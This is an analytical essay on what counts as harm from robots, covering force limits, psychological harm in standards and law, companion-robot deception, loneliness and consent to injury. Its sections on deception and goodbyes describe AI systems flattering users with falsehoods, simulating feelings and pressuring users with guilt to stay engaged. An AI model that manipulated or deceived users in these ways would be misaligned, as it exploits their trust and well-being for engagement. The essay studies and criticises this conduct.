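ISO (2016) restricts its specification to industrial robots, though it adds that the principles can be useful elsewhere, and DGUV excludes household robots from its guide. There are good reasons for caution, since older people begin to feel pain at lower pressures, according to *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain* (Lucas, Behrens and colleagues, 2026). Earlier work by the same group found that it takes about three times as much force to start an injury as to cause slight pain. This margin makes pain a useful warning, but a designer can't count on the same margin for a woman of 85 who takes blood thinners. Lucas and colleagues tested 11 men aged 23 to 58 and turned away applicants with clotting disorders or past injuries. That was sensible in an experiment that presses on people until it hurts, but it left out many of the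 people who need a care robot.

Pain is also a poor warning for people who have lost feeling in part of their body. Someone with nerve damage from diabetes may not notice a robot injuring her foot.

The speed formula also assumes that the body part can move away when hit, which a hand resting against a bed rail can't do. Zanella and colleagues point out that the specification doesn't adjust its collision model for this, and they recommend treating a trapped body part as immovable. The highest allowed robot speed for contact with the hand then drops from 1.36 to 0.32 m/s, even with the force limit for brief impacts.

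The formula can permit speeds that are too high for children. Replacing only the adult's head with the 2.7 kg head of a child dummy raises the permitted speed for the face from 0.14 to 0.16 m/s, because a lighter head is easier to knock aside. To protect children, the formula needs force limits measured for children rather than adults.

In *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, Paez-Granados and Billard (2022) drove a wheeled robot into dummies of a man and of a child aged three to five. At 3.1 m/s, the 60 kg robot gave the child about a one in three chance of a serious chest injury. The man's main risk at that speed was a broken shin, because the robot reached only his lower legs. At 1.5 m/s or less, the impacts on the child's head and chest carried no significant risk of serious injury, although a fall afterwards could still cause severe injury.

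In their simulations, however, a blow to the head at only 0.15 m/s could concuss a child under 18 kg. The adult formula permits a 60 kg robot to strike a forehead at 0.17 m/s, so a robot that obeys this factory limit could still concuss a toddler.

RTP's *Menina de cinco anos perde quatro dentes após ser atingida por robô* (2026) reports an accident in China in which a humanoid robot hit a five-year-old girl, who lost four teeth. Nine months later, there was still no agreement about compensation.

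### The standard for personal care robots

ISO has a separate standard, ISO 13482 (ISO, 2014), for robots that help people outside industry. It covers mobile servants, physical assistants and robots that carry people, all meant to serve users "irrespective of age or capability". It requires makers to design out hazards where they can, protect people from those that remain, and tell users about them.

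ISO is revising the standard. It put a draft to a vote between August and November 2024 (ISO, 2024), and by June 2026 it listed a final draft in its approval phase. The new title refers to service robots, and the scope now includes commercial as well as personal uses but still excludes medical ones. In August, the testing company Intertek was already advertising a webinar on "EN ISO 13482:2026".

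According to IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), the revision covers hazard identification, risk assessment and scenarios of use, but doesn't set limits for the home or propose test methods. Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, regards this as a serious gap. The omission at least reflects a lack of data, since nobody has tested pain thresholds on a representative group of frail people, and a number borrowed from healthy adults could give false confidence. But it leaves each maker to decide how hard a robot may press on an old man's arm. Better data may come from a new ISO project on biomechanical thresholds, which began in June 2025 according to DIN's *Collaborative Safety*.

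Limits on force would not be enough if the robot failed to detect the person. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) describes how a standard for driverless trucks tests their sensors with two dark cylinders, one for a standing person and one for a person lying down. Such tests depend on assumptions about who will be there and how they will behave. Children and old people may not recognise a hazard or be able to get out of its way.

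The standard covers distress less fully. *Who Owns The Robot?* (2025), a study of public attitudes to robots that support wellbeing, observed that the 2014 edition did not appear to address psychological and emotional safety. The study also found that participants worried about children becoming inappropriately attached to such robots. The 2024 draft does contain a clause on mental stress, about a page long, and another on making people aware that a robot is near.

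### A fright in Macau

A case from March 2026 shows why the awareness clause matters. A woman in Macau, aged 70 according to Geo News (2026), was looking at her phone on an evening walk when she noticed a humanoid robot behind her. She shouted at it that it was making her heart race. CBS News' *Woman hospitalized after being startled by humanoid robot*, which relies on a police statement to AFP, reports that the robot did not touch her and she had no injuries, but she felt unwell and needed hospital treatment. The hospital discharged her, and she did not press charges.

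The robot belonged to an education centre that was using it for publicity. The centre's head told reporters that the robot was simply waiting behind her on a narrow pavement, and that its lights may have startled her when she turned round, according to The Indian Express' *Tech needs manners*. He had a reason to favour this version, but nothing in the police account contradicts it. The robot followed pre-set instructions under remote supervision, so a person may have been able to move it away.

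The robot applied no force to the 70-year-old woman it frightened, so a measure of harm based on force would record none. On the counterfactual comparative account, the robot did harm her, because without it she would have walked home instead of spending the evening in hospital. The case is less clear under Feinberg's distinction between hurting and harming. A fright that passes in a minute only hurts her, but an evening in hospital interferes with her interests. A racing heart can also be directly dangerous at her age, so a robot can affect a person's body without touching her.

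A threshold for fright is hard to find because fright depends so much on the person and the setting. 최 (2026) reported in *마주친 사람마다 기겁…中 병원에 설치된 인간형 로봇, 하루 만에 철거* that a large hospital in Nanjing installed a woman-shaped humanoid robot to guide patients, then removed it after a day because it frightened them and their visitors. The head of the centre said that people elsewhere had liked the robot. Researchers cannot find a limit for fright by increasing it in even steps on 100 volunteers, as they can with force. A designer can still reduce fright by having the robot approach from the front, make a sound and keep its distance.

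### Psychological harm in standards and law

British and European rules recognise psychological harm but set very different thresholds for it.

The lowest threshold is in BS 8611, the British Standards Institution's 2016 guide to the ethical design of robots, revised in 2023. The first edition defined "ethical harm" as anything likely to compromise psychological, social or environmental well-being. Its examples include stress, embarrassment, anxiety and humiliation. The woman in Macau clearly suffered some of these.

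The EU Machinery Regulation of 2023 covers psychological stress but sets no limit on how much is acceptable. Makers must eliminate the stress that a machine's operators face or reduce it to the minimum possible. They must also consider the stress of interacting with a machine that shares a space with people. Where relevant, machines that change their own behaviour must communicate what they are about to do. A robot that announced itself might not have frightened anyone on that pavement. However, the regulation excludes some household appliances covered by other EU safety rules, so it may not cover every small companion robot.

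The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation for injuries from defective products without proving that the maker was careless. Injury now includes "medically recognised" damage to psychological health, which the preamble explains as damage that affects the victim's general state of health and could require therapy or treatment. A brief fright would probably not qualify, but a lasting anxiety disorder could. The victim would also have to show that the robot was defective, and a robot that waits for someone to move may be working as intended.

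The EU AI Act sets the highest threshold. It bans AI systems that use manipulation or deception, or exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or hardship, to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause or are likely to cause "significant harm". The preamble describes this as a sufficiently important adverse effect on physical or psychological health or on financial interests. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines add that the assessment should consider how severe, lasting and reversible the harm is, and how vulnerable the person is. The Macau case would not come under this ban, because nobody was trying to manipulate the woman.

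| Text | Effect that counts | Consequence | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| BS 8611 | Stress, embarrassment, anxiety and similar effects | Designers should assess and reduce the risk | Voluntary guidance since 2016 |
| Machinery Regulation | Psychological stress | Makers must minimise it before they sell the machine | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| Product Liability Directive | Medically recognised damage to psychological health | Compensation | Covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 |
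| AI Act | Significant harm through manipulation or exploitation | A ban, with heavy fines | The ban has applied since 2 February 2025 |

The differences partly reflect what is at stake for the designer or company, since the threshold rises with the seriousness of the consequence. Asking designers to consider embarrassment places little burden on them, but it would be absurd to fine a company every time its robot embarrassed somebody. Hoje Macau's *Pequim prepara limites ao “acompanhamento emocional excessivo” de robôs humanoides* (2026) reports that China is preparing rules against "excessive" emotional companionship from humanoid robots, which will require a similar decision about how much is excessive.

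The First Law does not distinguish degrees of harm. If its threshold were as low as the one in BS 8611, a robot could not beat its owner at chess, since losing might embarrass him. If harm required a medical diagnosis, the robot could frighten him every night as long as he developed no diagnosable disorder. An absolute ban on harm needs a high threshold, and a robot then needs other, weaker rules for distress below it.

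### A fixed threshold or a personal one

The main advantage of a fixed threshold is that an inspector can test a robot against it before anyone buys the robot. Every maker faces the same test, and the robot doesn't need information about its owner's age, illnesses or fears.

People differ too much in their sensitivity to pain for one force limit to suit them all. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* (Han et al., 2022) found that the force at which pain began varied widely among the 40 men tested. At the most sensitive point, the average was 23.7 newtons, with a standard deviation of 16.7. A limit low enough for the most sensitive men would prevent a robot from giving the others a firm massage or stretching a stiff shoulder. The results varied this much even though all the participants were men, tested in a laboratory where the researchers made sure nobody was tired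 or hungry.

Each person's own threshold seems steadier. When Lucas and colleagues repeated a measurement three times on the same man, the results typically varied by about 14%. This suggests that a robot could learn how much pressure a particular owner tolerates, at least if she is healthy and can tell it when something hurts. It could start gently and ask before using more force, so it would not have to press until she complained.

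The people who would gain most from a personal pain limit are often the least able to help set it. Someone with advanced dementia may not report pain reliably, and pain thresholds can change with illness or mood. A personal limit also requires the robot to collect intimate medical information, and it can be abused if a maker or an impatient relative is able to raise it to get a job done faster. The owner may also want to raise the limit because she likes the pain, which is a question about consent.

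English law has long combined a fixed standard with attention to the victim's actual condition. In *Dulieu v White* (1901), a horse-drawn van crashed into a pub where a pregnant woman was working behind the bar. It didn't touch her, but the shock made her ill and she gave birth prematurely. The court accepted that she could claim. The judge remarked that a careless person can't escape liability just because the victim had an unusually thin skull or weak heart. In *Bourhill v Young* (1943), the House of Lords held that a driver may assume that people in the street have ordinary fortitude. Courts therefore use a fixed standard to help decide whether someone was careless about causing a shock, and the victim's actual condition to decide how much the careless person owes.

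It is reasonable to assume that people who meet a robot on a pavement have ordinary fortitude, though this is somewhat harsh on the woman in Macau. The assumption makes no sense in a care home, where the maker knows that the residents are frail. A fixed limit on force and speed during routine contact would be better there, and the robot could lower it for a particular person but never raise it on its own. To avoid frightening residents, the same kind of limit could apply to how close the robot comes and how fast it approaches. Emergencies need a separate rule, because catching a falling resident can take more force than any sensible limit for washing them would allow.

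## Can a robot harm someone who is content with it?

The woman in Macau shouted at the robot that frightened her, and a man gripped too hard by a robot will usually say so. But some of the harms that people fear from companion robots would bring no complaint. Imagine a widow who believes her robot is fond of her. She tells it about her day, rarely calls her sister now, and feels happier than she has for years. To judge whether the robot has harmed her, we could compare how she is with how she would otherwise have been, but we would need a measure of well-being. If well-being means feeling good, the robot has probably helped her. If it also depends on really being loved, or on knowing the truth about her situation, she may be worse off than she feels.

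### "Liar!"

In Asimov's story "Liar!", published in May 1941, ten months before "Runaround", a robot makes people happy by telling them falsehoods. A fault in assembly gives the robot, RB-34 or Herbie, the power to read minds. Susan Calvin is secretly in love with a colleague, Milton Ashe, and Herbie tells her that Ashe loves her and that the woman who once visited him is only his cousin. Herbie also tells Peter Bogert, who hopes to run the plant, that its director, Lanning, has already resigned and that Bogert will succeed him. None of this is true. Calvin starts to wear lipstick, and Ashe remarks that she talks as if she were happy about something. Then he tells her that he is marrying the visitor. When Calvin stumbles in to see Herbie, he insists that she is dreaming.

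Calvin realises that the First Law made Herbie lie. Because he reads minds, he can see hurt feelings and disappointed hopes. He counted these as injuries, so he told everyone what they wanted to hear. Calvin uses the same rule to destroy him. Lanning and Bogert want to know what went wrong in Herbie's assembly. He knows, but hearing it from a machine would wound their pride, and his refusal to tell them also hurts them. Calvin recites both halves of the dilemma until Herbie screams and collapses.

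Herbie's lie to Calvin did net harm on almost any account. An honest answer would have disappointed her once and spared her the humiliation. He considered only how she would feel in the next few minutes, and a robot that looked further ahead would have avoided the mistake. A lie that nobody ever discovers is a harder case. Suppose Ashe had moved away unmarried, and Calvin had believed for the rest of her life that he loved her. The lie would have made her happier and never hurt her feelings.

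### Pleasure, desire and objective goods

Philosophers often divide theories of well-being into three families, as Derek Parfit did in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). According to hedonism, a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure rather than suffering. According to desire theories, it goes well to the extent that the person actually gets what she wants, whether or not she believes she has. According to objective list theories, some things, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, are good for people even if they don't want or enjoy them.

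A hedonist has to conclude that the undiscovered lie was good for Calvin. A desire theorist can answer that she wanted Ashe to love her, not just to believe that he did, and he didn't love her. On an objective list theory, she lacks love and is badly wrong about an important part of her life. On both of these last two views, her happiness still counts, since most people want to be happy and most lists include pleasure, so a falsehood can be good for someone on balance.

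The best-known argument against hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give anyone who plugged in a perfect illusion of a wonderful life. Many people say they wouldn't plug in, apparently because they care about more than how life feels. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?*, Felipe De Brigard (2010) asked students to imagine that they had been living in such a machine all along and could now leave. About half chose to stay, so some of the reluctance to plug in may just be attachment to the life one already has. But the other half chose to leave, although he promised them nothing better outside, and their choice is hard to explain if hedonism is true.

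Regulators have not chosen between these theories. Boch (2025), in *From Pixels to Principles*, notes that psychologists distinguish well-being based on pleasure from well-being based on purpose. She adds that UNESCO, the World Health Organization and the EU all warn about the psychological effects of AI without defining psychological harm precisely. A maker could try to show that its robot is harmless by measuring only how much people enjoy it.

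### The argument from deception

The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow objected to robot companions when Sony was advertising its robot dog AIBO as having "real emotions and instincts". *The March of the Robot Dogs* (Sparrow, 2002) argues that a real dog shares a walk with its owner because the dog experiences the walk too. AIBO experiences nothing, so anyone who loves it as they would love a dog must be mistaken about it at some level. Sparrow thinks that people have a weak duty to themselves to see the world accurately, and that designers who intend or foresee the mistake wrong the owner. He does not object to robots as toys, and compares giving one to an elderly relative with giving them a television or a spinning top.

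Sparrow and Sparrow's *In the Hands of Machines* (2006) argues that a robot that makes someone happy only by misleading them doesn't improve that person's well-being, and that using it harms them. Most people want others to love and care for them, and merely believing that others do doesn't satisfy that want. A hedonist would reject the argument because it assumes that well-being depends on more than how people feel.

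Even a desire theorist has reason to doubt that the robot harms the widow. She wanted love before it arrived and didn't have it. The robot cheered her up but left that desire unmet, which looks more like failing to benefit her than harming her. The argument needs a further loss to show harm. One candidate is the frustration of her desire not to be fooled. This would make the deception a pro tanto harm, though her happiness could still outweigh it. Another is the loss of contact with her sister, whom she no longer rings.

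Sparrow and Sparrow give a practical reason to expect that kind of loss. Care home residents often get their human contact from the people who wash them or clean their rooms. Because staff made up 75–80% of operating costs in Australian high-care homes, Sparrow and Sparrow expected managers to replace people with robots, whatever the designers intended. They also objected to asking old people whether they would rather have a robot than nothing. A fair poll would explain what the robot can do and offer real alternatives, such as shorter visits from a human carer. Whether a robot that comforts a resident also harms her therefore depends on the alternative. It does her good if she would otherwise sit alone, but it may harm her if the proper comparison is a cleaner who stopped to chat.

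In *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* (2020), the computer scientists Amanda and Noel Sharkey take a more moderate view. They argue that deception doesn't require intent. Viceroy butterflies mislead birds by looking like an inedible species. Some people with dementia mistake toy dolls for real babies and give up their beds for them, although the makers designed the dolls for children. A robot deceives in the same way if its appearance or behaviour makes somebody believe that it feels or understands. But the Sharkeys judge such deceptions by their effects, and they regard some as harmless fun.

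The Sharkeys worry that people with robot companions may neglect other people, and that relatives may visit less often because they think the robot is company enough. A child might get used to a companion that always agrees and never learn the give and take of friendship. People may also trust the robot with decisions it can't make. For example, a robot minding a child would have to distinguish between a child using scissors for a craft project and one about to put them in a toaster. The Sharkeys rely on indirect evidence for the damage to attachment in very young children, because a direct experiment would be unethical. This evidence comes from Romanian orphanages and from infant monkeys whose only company was a wire or cloth "mother". These are cases of extreme deprivation, and they reveal little about a child who has loving parents and plays with a robot for an hour a day.

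### Knowing pretence and kind lies

The philosophers Tom Sorell and Heather Draper define deception much more narrowly. For them, a robot deceives only if its designers intend people to take it for a real animal or person, and few designers do. This seems too narrow, because the widow can know that her robot is a machine and still believe that it misses her.

A better reply is that people play along. Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate "deception" phenomena*, compares such technology with stage magic, where the performer and the audience create the illusion together. The widow who says good night to her robot may know it is a machine, just as people who cry at a play know it is fiction. Sparrow anticipated this reply and argued that people who truly love a robot while admitting what it is must unconsciously hold mistaken beliefs. That is hard to test, and people grieve for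 characters in novels without believing, even unconsciously, that they are real. As the Sharkeys point out, the comparison with magic works less well for small children and people with dementia, who may not know that they are watching a trick.

Some lies may also be kind. An article in Technology and Society suggests that a rescue robot might deceive a panicking person to calm them and help them survive, and that robots caring for people with dementia might have similar reasons. Herbie's lies failed because the truth came out. If a woman can't remember her husband's death, telling her each time she asks may repeat the shock, while she is unlikely to discover a gentle evasion later. This defence depends heavily on her condition, and a robot that misjudged it would risk being found out, as Herbie was.

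Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, thinks that critics have confused different kinds of deception:

- External state deception concerns the world outside the robot, like Herbie's claim that Ashe was in love.
- Superficial state deception suggests that the robot has a feeling or ability that it lacks.
- Hidden state deception conceals one that it has, as when a robot turns its eyes away while a hidden camera goes on recording.

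Danaher would judge a robot's lies about the outside world as we judge lies between people. He thinks superficial state deception is usually not deception. A woman can't look inside her husband's mind, so his behaviour is her best evidence that he loves her. Danaher argues that a robot's behaviour deserves the same weight if it is consistent and complete enough. He calls this view ethical behaviourism. It covers only what we are entitled to believe when deciding how to treat a robot, and leaves open what goes on inside it. On this view a robot could be a real friend, which makes concealment worse, because a friend who spies on you has betrayed you. Danaher recommends always checking whose purposes the robot's signals serve.

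Danaher's test is harder for present robots to pass than it sounds. A machine that asks about a bad back but shows no other sign of concern behaves only a little like a friend. People also have evidence besides behaviour. If a company chose the words "I missed you" because they keep customers subscribed, the widow has good reason to discount them. Danaher could count the company's aim as a hidden state, but then many displays of affection by commercial robots would fall into his most serious category.

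The public seems less accepting of simulated feelings than Danaher is. AIhub's *Will humans accept robots that can lie* (2024) describes a survey in which almost 500 people judged three robots. One told a woman with Alzheimer's disease that her dead husband would soon be home, another filmed a visitor while it cleaned, and a third pretended that moving furniture hurt it. Respondents accepted the lie that spared the woman pain, but not robots misleading people about their own capabilities, and they often blamed developers or other third parties. Opinions can't refute a moral argument, but these give makers reason to doubt that customers will regard fake pain as innocent.

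### The robot seal in dementia care

Much of the best evidence comes from studies of PARO, a furry robot that imitates a baby seal and responds to touch and sound. Wendy Moyle and colleagues (2017) tested it in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia Symptoms*, a trial with 415 residents of 28 Australian care homes. They randomly assigned each home to PARO, PARO with its robotic features switched off, or usual care. Residents in the two PARO groups spent 15 minutes alone with the seal three times a week for ten weeks.

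On video, residents with the working seal showed more pleasure and less agitation than those in usual care. The difference in agitation was 3.33 points on the trial's measure (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 5.79), but a standard agitation questionnaire showed no difference between the groups. Compared with the switched-off seal, the working one had a clear advantage only in engagement, as residents looked at it and talked to it more.

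*How do “robopets” impact the health and well-being of residents*, a systematic review, combined the agitation results of this trial and a smaller one. PARO reduced agitation by 0.32 standard deviations compared with usual care (0.04 to 0.61), a fairly small effect. Four studies together showed no effect on depression (0.09, from −0.21 to 0.39).

The switched-off seal matters for Sparrow's argument because, if a soft toy calms people almost as well as a robot that seems to enjoy their company, simulated emotion can't explain most of the benefit. The evidence isn't decisive, since some residents may have thought the toy was alive, as others think dolls are. Another hint comes from *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people*, a review that also covers pet robots. It reports that people with milder cognitive impairment and less agitation gained more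 from a ten-week PARO programme. They are presumably also the people most likely to know that the seal is a machine.

In another trial, carers benefited most clearly. *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* compared one session a week with three over a month, among 85 people in six group homes. Three sessions reduced the burden on carers by 3.29 points more than one did (0.32 to 6.26). The difference in residents' symptoms, 1.98 points, could have been due to chance (−0.15 to 4.10). Relieving carers is valuable and may improve care, but it also gives a home a reason to leave residents with the robot for longer, which is how Sparrow and Sparrow expected human contact to disappear.

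These trials measured mood, behaviour and symptoms, so they are most relevant to a hedonist account of harm. A resident who is calmer with PARO benefits on any plausible theory of well-being, but the scales don't measure whether she would have preferred a visitor.

### Loneliness and dependence

The Conversation's *Could robots help tackle loneliness* (2026) defines loneliness as feeling that one's relationships are insufficient and wanting more or better contact. The widow could become less lonely in this sense by making friends or by no longer wanting them. A questionnaire may give the same score in both cases. A desire theorist might worry about the second case, and an objective list theorist certainly would. The article favours technology that encourages people to see their friends. It describes a pilot in south-west England that offers AI companions to old people waiting for a human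 befriender, and a West Berkshire trial of robotic pets in care homes.

Robots with bodies have produced some encouraging results, mostly in small or short studies. *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia* lists a New Zealand trial that compared PARO with crafts, films or bingo for 12 weeks. Loneliness fell slightly in the PARO group, but each group had only 17 people. In *Mental Health, AI-based Care Robots and Fair Access to Healthcare*, Kropf (2025) cites work in England and Japan in which care robots that adapted to people's cultures seemed to protect their mental health. Kropf also warns that most studies end before the novelty wears off.

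The larger recent experiments tested chatbots without bodies, and their results may not carry over to a robot that people can touch. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that a conversation with a chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as one with another person, and more than watching videos. The effect recurred daily over a week. In *Is a random human peer better than a highly supportive chatbot in reducing loneliness over time?* (2026), Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues followed about 300 new university students for two weeks. Texting a randomly chosen fellow student reduced their loneliness, but using a chatbot designed to be supportive did no better than writing a short journal entry. The two results are compatible if a chatbot relieves loneliness briefly but doesn't help people make friends.

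In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2025) ran a four-week trial of ChatGPT with 981 adults. They varied whether people typed or talked to it, and whether the conversations were personal. The people who used it most each day were lonelier, more dependent on it, and socialised less. The researchers assigned the type of chatbot at random but let people decide how long to use it, so lonely people may have talked to it more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. The study gives grounds for watching heavy users, but it can't show that the chatbot made them lonely.

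Dependence isn't harmful in itself, since people depend on glasses and on their spouses. It becomes a problem when it crowds out things the person values, or when someone else can exploit it. The Sharkeys mention that a company could use a person's bond with a robot to sell products, and that old people may tell secrets to a robot that passes them on.

### Goodbyes

A companion's reply to a goodbye is a good test of whose interests it serves. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas and colleagues (2025) examined 1,200 farewells to popular companion apps, which are again chatbots without bodies. Roughly four in ten replies used emotional pressure. Some made the user feel guilty for leaving or hinted at something they would miss, and others described the character physically holding the user back. One wellness app used none of these tactics.

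In experiments with 3,300 American adults, manipulative replies increased engagement after users said goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed because they were curious or angry, and enjoyment did not explain the effect. Even a hedonist, who would normally take time spent as a sign of pleasure, would find the practice hard to defend. A few unwanted minutes are a small loss, far below the significant harm that the EU's ban on manipulative AI requires, but the loss grows if it happens every night to someone who should be asleep.

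A robot following the First Law might say the same things for a kinder reason. If it predicts that the widow will feel lonely once she turns it off, the inaction clause gives it a reason to keep her talking, just as it gave Tony a reason to court Claire Belmont. Removing the commercial motive would therefore not stop the pressure unless the robot also treated her evening with her sister as good for her, even on nights when she would feel happier staying in.

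A companion robot can also harm people when it stops working. Embodied, a Californian company, sold a talking robot called Moxie for around $800 to families with children aged about five to ten. In December 2024 the company announced that it was closing because a funding round had collapsed. Moxie needed the company's servers to hold a conversation, so the robots would soon stop working. Embodied sent parents a letter to help them explain this to their children, and some parents posted videos of their children crying. The company later released software that let technically minded owners run the robot from a home computer.

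These children had probably been content with Moxie until then. If harm means ending up in a worse condition than before, the shutdown harmed them, because they lost a companion. On the counterfactual comparative account, buying the robot may still have been good for them overall, if a year of company outweighed the grief, but that would not excuse the way it ended. Children also lose pets and grandparents, and most recover, but Embodied had more control over this loss. It could have built Moxie to run without its servers from the start, or set aside money for a long period of notice. Either would have cost money, but parents could have weighed the higher price before their children became attached.

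## Does consent stop an injury from being a harm?

Some people want a robot to hurt them. In October 2018, the website Gizmodo asked eight researchers whether a robot built for BDSM would break the First Law. BDSM stands for bondage, discipline and sadomasochism, sexual practices in which consenting adults may restrain or hurt each other. Gizmodo Australia printed the answers in full. The question of whether consent makes a difference also applies to robots that help with surgery or boxing practice.

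### What the panel answered

Cansu Canca, who founded the AI Ethics Lab, thought the robot would comply unless BDSM is harmful between people or has different effects when one partner is a machine. She argued that discomfort doesn't prove harm, since dentistry and endurance sports are uncomfortable too. Without evidence that people who practise BDSM damage themselves or others, she saw no reason to call it harmful. But she allowed that a robot might make a difference, because it removes the trust between two people and can collect intimate data.

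Patrick Lin reached the same conclusion by considering net harm. The person presumably welcomes the pain because the pleasure outweighs it, much as the benefit of healthy teeth outweighs a child's discomfort at the dentist. But net harm doesn't depend on consent. A robot would do no net harm by whipping a man who had refused but turned out to enjoy it, while a man who had agreed but hated it would be worse off.

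Lin also distinguishes harm from wrongful harm, which handles these cases better. In a longer essay that Forbes published on 15 October 2018, Lin describes a boxer who knocks out an opponent's tooth with an ordinary punch. The opponent has suffered a harm but not a wrongful one, because he agreed to fight and knew the risk. A robot that carried on after its owner protested would wrong the owner by overriding his wishes and by disobeying an order, which breaks the Second Law. Only this part of Lin's argument explains why the robot has to ask for consent.

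Ryan Calo, a law professor, also used boxing as an example. The law defines battery as unwanted touching that is harmful or offensive. A punch looks like battery, but the boxer can point out that her opponent chose to step into the ring. Similarly, a robot that hurts a willing person violates the First Law on its face, but not in a way that calls for a remedy. Calo added that without this distinction a robot couldn't drag an injured person out of a burning building, because moving her would hurt. The rescue example doesn't depend on consent, since she may be unconscious, but it does support his broader point that a rule against injury needs exceptions.

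Tom Sorell disagreed with all of them. He argued that injury is what distinguishes sadomasochistic sex from tamer kinds, so a theory on which consent makes the injury disappear can't describe the practice. A robot that inflicts such injuries on command is therefore disobeying Asimov's laws. The wording of the First Law supports Sorell, because the clause on a robot's own actions forbids it to "injure", and the word "harm" appears only in the clause on inaction. Bethany Monaghan Wilson, a graduate student who had written a thesis on sex robots and the law, overlooked this when she argued that BDSM aims at pain and that the law mentions only harm. But Sorell's reading would also forbid a robot to perform surgery or pierce an ear, which is a good reason to rewrite the law.

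Wilson also argued that the sex robots of 2018 could remember only simple facts about their users and couldn't tell pain from harm, so they wouldn't know anyone's limits, though they were also too weak to do much damage. Julie Carpenter, who studies how people interact with new technology, similarly argued that a robot that understood injury as subtly as people do would not break the law in a safe and consensual encounter, but one without that understanding might misjudge the situation and break it. She asked whether it would assess injury differently for an old person and a young one, or wrongly assume that everyone is able-bodied. Wilson's point about memory is out of date, since companion robots can now recall what their owners told them days earlier. But remembering that a woman dislikes something doesn't enable a robot to judge how badly a blow has injured her.

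Ruth Aylett, a computer scientist, considered the shortcut of calling a robot's action harmful if we would call it harmful when a person did it. She had doubts about this because a robot isn't a person. The shortcut also requires us to have settled which injuries people may inflict on each other with consent, and we haven't.

### Injury in the old sense

Sorell mentioned Thomas Hobbes as a philosopher who denied that anything done with a person's consent can be an injury. Hobbes argued this in *Of Other Lawes of Nature*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651). He held that people start with a right to do as they please, and that injustice consists in breaking an agreement to give up part of that right. If a man has made no such agreement with his neighbour, he breaks none by hitting him. If he has made one, the neighbour releases him from it by asking to be hit, so the blow is not an "injury" in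 either case.

The argument works because Hobbes used "injury" to mean injustice and "damage" to mean the loss itself. If a master orders his servant to give money to a stranger and the servant doesn't, the master suffers the injury and the stranger suffers the damage. So a man who asks for a whipping suffers damage without injury, which is close to Sorell's view. Pomona's *Injury vs. harm* (2007), a class handout, quotes another passage in which Hobbes says that creatures without reason, such as bees and ants, can't distinguish injury from damage. A robot that measures only how hard it is pressing can't distinguish them either.

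Aristotle had drawn a similar line in *Questions about doing and suffering injustice*, a chapter of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He held that people can willingly suffer harm but not injustice. In Homer, Glaucus trades gold armour worth a hundred oxen for bronze armour worth nine, which is a terrible bargain, but nobody treats him unjustly. Roman lawyers put the idea in a maxim, *volenti non fit injuria*, meaning that no *injuria*, or wrong, is done to a willing person. In modern English an injury is usually a wound, and in that sense the maxim is false, because a boxer who agrees to a fight can still be wounded in it.

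Feinberg (1986), in *Harm to Self*, used "harm" in two senses. In the broader sense, a harm is a setback to a person's interests. Consent removes the wrong but not the setback, and Feinberg called what remains a "non-wrongful harm". In the narrower sense, which he used when discussing what the state may punish, a setback is a harm only if it is also a wrong. He meant this sense for legislators, so a designer should be careful about copying it into a robot. A good reason not to imprison people for doing something to each other doesn't automatically justify building a machine that does it.

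Some philosophers doubt that consent always removes even the wrong. Schaber (2020), in *The Volenti Maxim*, argues that people can release others only from duties that are sensitive to consent, so breaking any other duty wrongs the person who agreed, even if their consent was valid. *Consent to Harm* (2009) discusses whether violations of dignity, as opposed to physical harm, might be impossible to consent to. These limits are plausible in extreme cases, such as an amputation for no reason, but they are hard to apply elsewhere, because people who find whipping degrading and people who enjoy it will disagree about whether it violates such a duty.

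### How much injury the law lets people accept

The judges of the House of Lords, then the highest court, disagreed about this question in *Regina -v- Brown (Anthony)* (1993), usually called *R v Brown*. A group of men had hurt one another in private for sexual pleasure, with code words to make it stop. Both sides accepted that nobody had complained to the police or suffered permanent injury, and officers found out only because they were investigating something else. Five of the men appealed against their convictions, and the Lords rejected the appeals by three votes to two.

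Consent prevents a conviction for common assault, such as a slap that leaves no real mark. The majority held that it generally does not prevent one for "actual bodily harm", which covers any hurt or injury that interferes with health or comfort and is more than "transient and trifling". The threshold is low. Lord Jauncey had no doubt that the seven or eight marks left by a caning in a 1934 case were enough. Once an injury reaches the threshold, consent prevents a conviction only in recognised exceptions. Lord Templeman listed surgery, ritual circumcision, tattooing, ear-piercing and violent sports, including boxing.

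Lord Templeman had several reasons for not accepting consent as a defence to injuries inflicted in sadomasochism. The participants couldn't predict how badly they would hurt each other, some of them used drink and drugs, and some were young men whose consent he thought dubious or worthless. He also believed that society should protect itself against people who enjoy cruelty. Some of these reasons don't apply to robots. A robot can keep to a set force, can't be impaired by drink or drugs, and as far as anyone knows takes no pleasure in hurting people. The worry about dubious consent still applies fully, and so does his remark that "no one can feel the pain of another".

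The two dissenting judges would have given consent more weight. Lord Slynn pointed out that actual bodily harm covers a wide range of injuries, and he would have let adults consent in private to anything short of really serious injury. Lord Mustill found no general theory of consent and violence in the earlier cases. He could not explain why professional boxing is legal, since each boxer tries to knock the other unconscious, and concluded that society chooses to tolerate it. He thought consent was essential to surgery but not a full explanation of why it is legal, because surgeons cut much deeper than consent could otherwise allow. If he is right, the opponent's consent is only part of the reason Calo's boxer escapes punishment, at least in England.

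The majority started from the rule that causing bodily harm is a crime and asked whether there was a good reason to exempt these men, while Lord Mustill asked whether there was a good reason to punish them. He admitted that he would have reached a similar conclusion to Lord Jauncey's if he had started from the same place.

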